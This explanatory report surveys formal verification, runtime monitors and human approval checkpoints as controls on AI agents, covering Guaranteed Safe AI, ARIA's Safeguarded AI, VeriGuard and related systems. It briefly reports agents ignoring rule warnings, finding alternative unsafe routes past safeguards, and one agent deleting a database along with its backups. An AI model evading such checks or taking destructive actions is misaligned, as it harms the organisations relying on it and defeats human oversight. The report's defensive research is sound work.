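The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk. It advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. Because people tend to trust automated systems too much, it also recommends regular audits of human oversight, including how often reviewers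 overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

The framework's summary of recommended measures includes limits on access, human approval, testing, gradual roll-out and monitoring, but not computing a safe set. An organisation can follow this advice with a list of labelled tools, but such a list falls short in both of the framework's examples. A payment limit would not stop the split transfers in Marín and Chaudhary's example. A checkpoint for database deletions would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but the person approving the command would still have needed to know that it also deleted the backups.

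## Proposals to require a proof before high-impact actions

Singapore's guidance relies on a person to approve high-stakes actions, but that person may misjudge a command just as the agent did. A stricter approach would allow such an action only with a proof that its consequences are acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of this approach. It calls for developers of powerful AI systems to show that the risk of harm stays below a stated level, as makers of aircraft and medical devices must. It argues that testing alone cannot show this, because testers may miss a failure that an attacker later finds. The paper compares AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

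### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

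The world model corresponds to the dynamics model of the braking car, and the specification includes the failure set. A barrier certificate is one kind of proof that the verifier could check. The guarantee may also be a limit on the probability of harm.

The world model is necessary because most harms are effects that an action has on the world. A program can check a command for forbidden words without such a model, but it needs one to predict whether running the command will leave a company without its data.

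Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. World models range from none (level 0) and black-box simulators (level 1) to models that experts have fully audited (level 3) and models proven consistent with the laws of physics (level 4). Verifiers range from no guarantee (level 0) to a proof short enough for people to read (level 10), and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. The proof for the docking spacecraft reaches level 9 for verification. But its specification, a handwritten speed limit, reaches only level 3 out of 7, where level 7 would cover everything that people might want in every situation.

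### One shipment, from proposal to fallback

The figures in this example are invented. An agent manages a warehouse that supplies a medicine to local hospitals. The warehouse holds 900 doses and will receive 1,000 more in six days, then another 1,000 every ten days after that. The agent proposes to send 250 doses to another region, and doses that have left cold storage cannot come back.

The world model has two state variables, the stock s and the number of days t until the next delivery. The hospitals order at most 100 doses a day. The failure set contains every state with s < 0, where the warehouse has failed to fill an order. A barrier certificate also needs a fixed controller. After the proposed shipment, the controller here fills the hospitals' orders and sends nothing elsewhere.

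The agent submits its proposal together with the function B = 100t − s. The verifier checks three conditions:

- After the shipment, s is 650 and t is 6, so B is −50, which satisfies the requirement that B start at zero or below.
- In the failure set, s is negative and t is at least zero, so B is positive.
- Each day, t falls by 1 and s falls by at most 100, so B cannot rise. When a delivery arrives, t goes from 0 to 10 and s rises by 1,000, so B stays the same.

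The proof succeeds and the shipment leaves. If the agent had proposed 400 doses, B would have started at 100 and the proof would have failed. The system would then have used its fallback policy, which is to keep filling orders and send nothing elsewhere. This certificate allows shipments of up to 300 doses.

The verifier doesn't need to know how the agent found B. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and that a few hundred lines of code can do the checking. If the controller were a neural network, the check would need the methods used for the spacecraft.

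The proof assumes that the hospitals never order more than 100 doses a day. Suppose they order 90 on the first day and 180 on the second. The warehouse then has 380 doses left for the remaining four days, so B is 20 and the guarantee no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup ready. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup has a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. The warehouse's backup could ration the medicine and place an emergency order.

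They also show how to account for uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1% per day, that is 99% over ten days but only 69% over a year. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This improves the long-run odds only if the new check can detect that the model has become wrong, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

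### Safety without a full account of human values

The warehouse specification includes only one outcome to avoid and leaves out almost everything else people care about. Dalrymple's earlier plans for safe AI depend on the hypothesis that this approach can also prevent catastrophes. He calls this the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions).

The hypothesis is about a set of measurements of finite histories in a world model, each zero or negative and understandable to people. According to the hypothesis, some such set exists for which humanity very probably survives if all the measurements stay near zero, and technology within reach of present science can keep them there. Nobody would first have to define a good life or settle disputes about ethics.

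A sound engineer can protect people's hearing at a concert by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, without a theory of what makes music good. Dalrymple hoped to prevent catastrophes in a similar way, by using a mathematical account of boundaries, such as the one between a person's body and the outside world, and forbidding an AI to cross them. This would restrict what the AI could be used for. It might protect people from violence or pandemics, but it probably couldn't treat cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

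The hypothesis is untested. The decibel limit works because doctors know how noise damages the ear, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Dalrymple was also optimistic about relying on a partial specification for a short period, perhaps weeks, while people looked for a better solution, and relying on one for decades would be riskier.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

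The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, is testing part of this approach through a programme launched by Dalrymple. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme has three technical areas and began with a £3.5 million funding call for the first (ARIA, 2024).

According to the programme's current director, the original plan had two goals (Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, revised thesis, May 2026). The first was to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The second was to use that success to help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that first verifies the AI's outputs.

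The programme has changed both its methods and its second goal. In late 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to train specialised AI models because general models had improved faster than expected. Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, explaining that AI had progressed fast enough to falsify "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects against a dangerous model only if people cannot use the model without it. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple has become the programme's technical adviser.

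A gatekeeper could still use these tools. Ammann says the tools should support certificates that include barrier functions and control barrier functions. For physical systems, she describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. This is the Simplex arrangement. Possible test domains include operating systems, cryptographic software, power grids, transport and medical devices.

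Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a program's behaviour is easier to model than a hospital's. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified software components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by security testers. She adds that the effort needed for a proof has historically grown steeply with the size of the system.

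The results so far are mostly groundwork. In the project that ARIA describes in most detail, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and began working with industrial partners. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought some teams to verify security-critical components and others to attack them. ARIA is accepting another round of proposals until 31 October 2026, and the programme ends in late 2027.

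### No complete model of the world

One of the proposal's co-authors answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* and calls the critiques by Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds the two most substantive.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he writes, a prover would need more accurate data about the present state of the world than any software could obtain. He also interprets the proposal's supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that this misreads them, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm.

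Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the broader objection and gave three answers. The first is that the world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is correct in principle, but the hard part is then estimating the uncertainty, as with ε in the warehouse example.

Their second answer is that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the gatekeeper might approve. The AI's predictions may also be encoded in a neural network that nobody can audit.

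The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor can challenge the figure of 100 doses a day much more easily than an unwritten assumption behind an informal judgement.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to describe a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to hold for all of them, as the warehouse model does for orders between 0 and 100 doses. A critic in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could do this for human psychology, since the proposal is meant to cover AI systems able to manipulate people. Almost no action will pass if the set includes every reaction that a conversation might provoke, just as no moving car was safe once the model allowed for black ice, but if the set is narrower, somebody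 has to show that people won't behave in ways it excludes.

In the same discussion, a critic called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. That objection is strong for models of open-ended conversation but not for models of a warehouse. The critic also said that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is mistaken, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and the monitor checks whether that model is still accurate.

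### Harms that nobody wrote down

The warehouse proof covers the number of doses but not their expiry dates. An agent could send away 250 fresh doses and keep 650 that expire tomorrow, and the proof would still be valid. The specification also omits the other region, where patients may die if the gatekeeper refuses a shipment. An agent that optimises hard for some other goal is especially likely to find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss it as Goodhart's law: a measure that works well in normal conditions may stop working once it becomes a target.

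Some proponents suggest using several specifications at once, or cautious ones that deliberately forbid more than necessary. They also expect AI systems to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates conflict. Regulators and the public can also inspect a written specification and object to it.

Proponents mainly reply that other approaches to AI safety also require somebody to formalise what the AI should do. This is only partly true, because a person who reviews a shipment may notice the expiry dates even if no rule mentions them, while a proof checker tests only the properties it is given. A gatekeeper is therefore safer as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it.

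The problem is smaller when the specification is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, a program can check each order against it without a model of biology, but a new pathogen that is not on the list would pass. Their more ambitious example is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. This requires a model of how molecules cause disease. Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals for proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress, since researchers do not even know what much of human RNA does.

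### The cost of proof

Proofs about software already take a great deal of specialist labour. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of it. They describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and learns only mathematics and computer science, so that it would have little knowledge of the outside world and no way to influence it. They also argue that reuse reduces the labour needed for each system, because a specification and a verification method can serve many later systems, while tests have to be run again for each one.

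In the warehouse example, the same certificate can be reused for every later shipment with a single subtraction. Reuse helps much less when an agent drafts a contract and then changes a firewall, because each task needs its own world model and specification. The critic who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work such proofs could cover, and nobody appears to have a good estimate.

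Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software. But he doesn't regard this as a substitute for work on AI safety, and he thinks a plan to build such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Requiring proofs only for high-impact actions takes less work than requiring them for every action, provided the system can identify the high-impact ones. Reversibility classes are one way to select them, but a gatekeeper that checks only the selected actions would miss a series of actions that each look harmless but together cause harm.

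### A proven policy with unproven inputs

Existing systems for language-model agents prove much less than the 2024 proposal asks for. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) verifies the rule that decides whether an action may go ahead. A user writes a request such as "The agent cannot send emails to non-company addresses". Language models turn the request into a policy, which is a short Python function that returns yes or no, and write formal constraints on that function. The system asks the user about ambiguities or, if no user is available, picks the most plausible reading. It then tests the policy and passes it to Nagini, a program verifier.

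Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the policy p runs, the conditions C_post hold when it finishes. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code. All this happens before deployment. During operation, the system runs the policy on each proposed action, which takes far less work than a proof.

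The policy needs structured inputs, such as a list of recipients, but the agent produces text. Another language-model component extracts the inputs, and no proof covers this step. In an example from the paper's prompt, the text contains a request for an e-mail to alex@example.com and to "Dona Jhonson", and the output lists the second recipient as dona@example.com, an address that appears nowhere in the text. A fully verified policy would still approve that address as internal, even if the agent then wrote to Dona's private account.

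Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, in which attackers try to make agents misuse their tools. They compared VeriGuard with a guardrail that asks a language model whether an action breaks the policy. Both defenses stopped every attack, so the table gives the attack rate only for undefended agents.

| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | With simple guardrail | With VeriGuard |
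|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their tasks, but the proof may have contributed little to this. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before the verification step. Results also depended heavily on how the system responded to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, blocking the whole action gave a completion rate of 38.1%, slightly below the simple guardrail's. Telling the agent which rule it had broken raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded because the agent could ignore the warning. Combining the warning with a block on the suspicious tool call gave the 63.3%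 completion rate in the table.

The guarantee covers the policy code for every input that meets the stated conditions. It doesn't show that the constraints match what the user wanted, which Miculicich and colleagues say a person has to check. It also doesn't cover what an approved action does to the outside world, because the proof doesn't model that world.

### Symbolic checks on each proposal

In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model proposes an action, and a symbolic program alone decides, by applying explicit rules, whether the action satisfies constraints such as a medication limit or a spending threshold. Over 28,080 test episodes with four language models, VerAct completed 80.1% successfully and never violated a constraint. Guardrails that rely on generated code completed only 15.4% successfully.

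Nguyen also tried having language models verify their own actions, which reduced performance by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and faulty arithmetic for 33.5%. Conventional programs handle time and arithmetic reliably, which is a good reason to use them for verification instead.

A correct checker with accurate information blocks every action that would break a stated constraint, so the absence of violations is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Obeying a limit at every step can still leave no acceptable option later. For example, a checker that enforces only a limit of four painkiller doses a day may approve all four before the evening, even if the patient will need one at night.

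*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) also checks actions against symbolic rules, which it derives for the task. It then allows the action, asks the user, or blocks the action with an explanation. With this exact check, the share of tasks with failures fell from 77% to 39% across 144 tasks.

### Safe actions and safe tasks

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) systematically reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for an agent's whole task. Runtime monitoring is the most mature way of enforcing rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach was at once sound, complete, scalable, faithful to the meaning of the requirements and able to preserve the agent's usefulness.

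Dantas and colleagues measure success by the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety rule. In one study of agents that handle transactions, the safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks met both conditions. The agents kept finding other unsafe routes, an effect known as the verifier tax. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of twelve attempts does so is 52%. A safeguard that blocked every unsafe action would prevent this, but the task might remain unfinished unless the agent could find a safe route.

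Writing the specification is the other weak point. When language models translated plain-language descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. With the rest, a verifier could produce a valid proof about the wrong problem. A language model also writes VeriGuard's constraints, though in a different formal language, and its error rate may differ.

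These figures are provisional. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty because each is based on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the verifier tax comes from a single study. Six of the 38 studies contain no testable claim about verification, such as papers on how to build agents. One reviewer selected the studies in a search that ended in May 2026, though three authors later independently screened the results of a repeated search and largely agreed with one another.
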